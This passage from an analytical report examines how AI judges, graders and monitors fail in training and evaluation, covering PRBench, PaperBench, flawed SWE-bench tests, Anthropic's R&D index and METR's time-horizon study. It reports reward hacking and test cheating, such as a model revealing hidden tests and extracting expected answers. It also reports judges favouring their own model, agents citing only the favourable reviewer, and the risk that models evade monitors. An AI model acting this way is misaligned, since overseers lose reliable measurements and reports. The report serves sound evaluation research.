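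A developer can combine these changes, but revising the checklist makes proxy scores hard to compare across steps, since a lower score may only mean that the checklist has become stricter. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this by measuring progress on separate questions with fixed, human-written checklists. Some criteria should also stay in place throughout training. If the mask left out the penalty for logging passwords half the time, a fix that logged them would often lose no points. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the dropout rate to zero for such criteria, but haven't tested this.

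## Checks against human graders and reports from systems in use

Changing a checklist or its scoring formula helps only if the judge applies the new version correctly. One way to check is to have experts grade the same work and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

### Agreement with experts

*PRBench*, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, compares AI judges with human experts on 101 tasks. For each task, two experts and three AI judges marked which checklist criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

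| Grader | Average Cohen's kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as closely as a second expert did, but the experts didn't agree especially closely with each other. Their kappa was 0.589, which means they gave different verdicts on about one criterion in five if each marked half of the criteria as met. In a separate check of the criteria, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9%, so two experts can accept a criterion as sound and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

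*PRBench* reports higher macro-F1 scores, both between judges and experts and between experts, than the earlier HealthBench study, in which doctors did the grading. The reason could be that the legal and financial criteria are easier to apply, not that the judges are better.

Agreement figures also don't show the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose 500 of 1,000 criteria are met. One judge wrongly credits 50 criteria and wrongly rejects 50. Another wrongly credits 100 and wrongly rejects none. Both judges are right 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.8, and their macro-F1 scores are almost equal. But the second gives false credit twice as often, so a policy in training would have twice as many false passes to exploit. *PRBench* also pooled the grades for both models' answers, and a pooled figure can't show favouritism like the 4.6 extra points that GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench.

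Grading an agent's research code is harder than grading an answer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI researchers worked with the papers' authors to write the checklists, which contain 8,316 criteria in total. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Before grading, they ran each submission on a fresh machine, which let them distinguish reproduced results from numbers the agent had typed in.

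To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated those grades as correct. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, and it cost about $66 per paper. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 at $830 per paper, GPT-4o scored 0.73, and random verdicts scored 0.49. These numbers don't show how often a second expert would have disagreed with the first, but Starace and colleagues consider the judge less accurate than an expert.

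The judge's error rate can't have been the same on all the work it graded. It was wrong on 17% of the criteria in the test. If it had given false credit for 17% of unmet criteria in every submission, no agent's average score could have been much below 17%. But agents built on GPT-4o averaged 4.1%, and those built on o3-mini 2.6%. Many of their failures were probably obvious. Also, if a submission had no script to run, it automatically failed every criterion about running the code or matching the results.

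### Why agreement on ordinary work doesn't carry over

A test against human graders measures the judge's average error on the kinds of work in the sample. If $P(x)$ is the share of work of kind $x$, and $f(x)$ is how often the judge gives false credit for unmet criteria in that kind of work, the overall rate of false credit is approximately

$$F = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Training can raise $F$ without changing any $f(x)$, because the policy learns to produce more of the work that the judge overrates. For example, a judge might give false credit on 5% of unmet criteria in most answers, but on 80% in answers that merely claim to meet the checklist. If 2% of answers make such claims, the overall rate is 6.5%. In the science run where the policy learned to make such claims, a phrase search flagged 75% of its responses. At that share, the overall rate in this example would be 61%.

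A test on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the weakness. The *PRBench* test covered two models' answers to 101 tasks, so if 2% of answers contained such claims, about four of the 202 would. Testing more answers of the same kind would make the 6.5% figure more precise but no more relevant to the trained policy.

This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed well with human experts on ordinary answers, still gave credit to a trained policy's answers when Mahmoud and colleagues' reference models did not.

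A developer should therefore ask people to grade some of the highest-scoring work from late in training and a random sample from the start, and should report false credit separately from wrongly rejected criteria. Starace and colleagues call for a related test using submissions written to fool the judge. The replications in their own test were written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, and none came from agents trained against the judge.

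### Tests that reject correct code

When a program checks a criterion, the result depends on whoever wrote the test instead of an AI judge's reading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 software problems, each with hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

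They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | A test imports a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| The tests check things the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed account includes faulty problem descriptions in that figure. The first two rows, which clearly concern the tests, add up to 54.3%.

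The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had difficulty solving, and a flawed test can itself make a problem hard to solve. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16.4%, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit. The audit provides good evidence about tests that reject correct code but very little about tests that accept incorrect code, because o3 would have passed those more easily, so OpenAI was less likely to audit those problems.

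A flawed test can still reward the wrong thing. If nobody could solve any of the 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that, for some problems, models from OpenAI and two other developers could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task. A higher score on this benchmark could therefore mean a model had seen more of the answers.

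OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

The operator's hidden variants in the revised bug-fixing checklist could have the same problem. Running them on several correct fixes written in different ways would reveal any test that accepts only one of those fixes. Running them on a few deliberately wrong fixes would reveal any test that is too lenient.

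### Anthropic's ratings of its own model's role

Developers also use their models to grade agents built on models from the same family. In *PaperBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini graded agents built on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, as well as on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the main comparison, but this doesn't rule out favouritism towards OpenAI's models, since Claude's lead might have been larger under another judge.

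Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the company's research they were leading. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, called "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

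Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for these measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. The 26% figure is sensitive to errors near the boundary between levels, because Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. If the raters wrongly moved one in ten of the less autonomous tasks up to AL4 and made no opposite errors, the true share would be about 19%.

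A constant leniency of this size can't easily explain the rise. If Claude was already collaborating on much of the work in February, the same leniency would have produced a figure above 1% then too. But the same rater could become more likely to overstate agents' role as they take on longer tasks and write more of the records. To check, outside researchers could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

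Replacing the AI raters with staff wouldn't necessarily help. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

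Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like the index, but these evaluators may be unable to publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

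### Research that the original authors rejected

The index adds up many separate tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each paper, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

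The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but gave up promising ideas after small experiments and drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. An agent could lead a quarter of a company's tasks, many of them well defined, and still be unable to answer an open research question. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on answering such questions. The human verdicts also have weaknesses. The reviewers judged only two projects, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

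The agents also had AI reviewers. One was a subagent, a helper process that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the authors' objections, including the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but didn't improve the research.

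The subagent's verdicts are weak evidence that an agent's own reviewer can be a strict judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the subagent was detecting poor quality or would have rejected any paper. The generated checklists for security reports also looked good until someone tried them on correct reports, because they had been tested only on reports that deserved rejection.

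One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were far more critical. Both agents gave the favorable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An operator who relies on several judges should collect their verdicts directly instead of letting the agent choose which ones to report.

### Three time horizons for one model

When an agent cheats on a test, the choice of how to score the attempt can matter more than any error by the judge. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time.

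METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
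|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester removes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 50 hours under the first rule, exactly 50 under the second, and above 50 under the third. Few very long tasks are available, so a handful of attempts can change the estimate substantially. In METR's data, removing the cheating attempts left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

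The rules make different assumptions about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats the exploit as if it were the skill the task was meant to measure. All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

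OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

### Detected cases and true rates

METR's report establishes that a current model cheats on tests and that the scoring rule can change the result more than twentyfold. It doesn't establish how often the model cheats in ordinary use, because METR tested a particular set of tasks and could count only what it detected. If $q$ is the true share of runs with a violation, $d$ is the chance of detecting one and $f$ is the chance of a false alarm, the share of runs that a monitor flags is

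$$D = q\,d + (1-q)\,f$$

In *PaperBench*, a monitor searched the agents' logs for banned websites, and after manual review the researchers disqualified 10 of 646 runs, or 1.5%. If the review removed all the false alarms and the monitor caught half of the violations, the true rate would be about 3%. The monitor looked only for listed addresses, so it would have missed an agent that found code from a banned site on an unlisted one.

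Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret without $d$ and $f$. Business Today reports that in August 2026 the company's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents, or over 21,000 in total. This could mean that violations are extremely rare or that the monitor misses most of them.

A fall in $D$ is just as ambiguous, since agents may be breaking fewer rules or hiding their violations better. In its discussion of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning. But METR warned that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

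Counts of detected cases don't identify the cause either. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they reviewed the code and model calls from their research projects, but they used a different model, and their agents had no hidden tests to exploit. None of these reports shows the effect of the judge and agent sharing a model family. Measuring that would require comparing judges from different families on the same work, as Awuni and colleagues did.

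Developers could at least estimate $d$ by planting known violations among real runs and publishing the share their monitor catches. The estimate would probably be too high, as with planted faults in run records.
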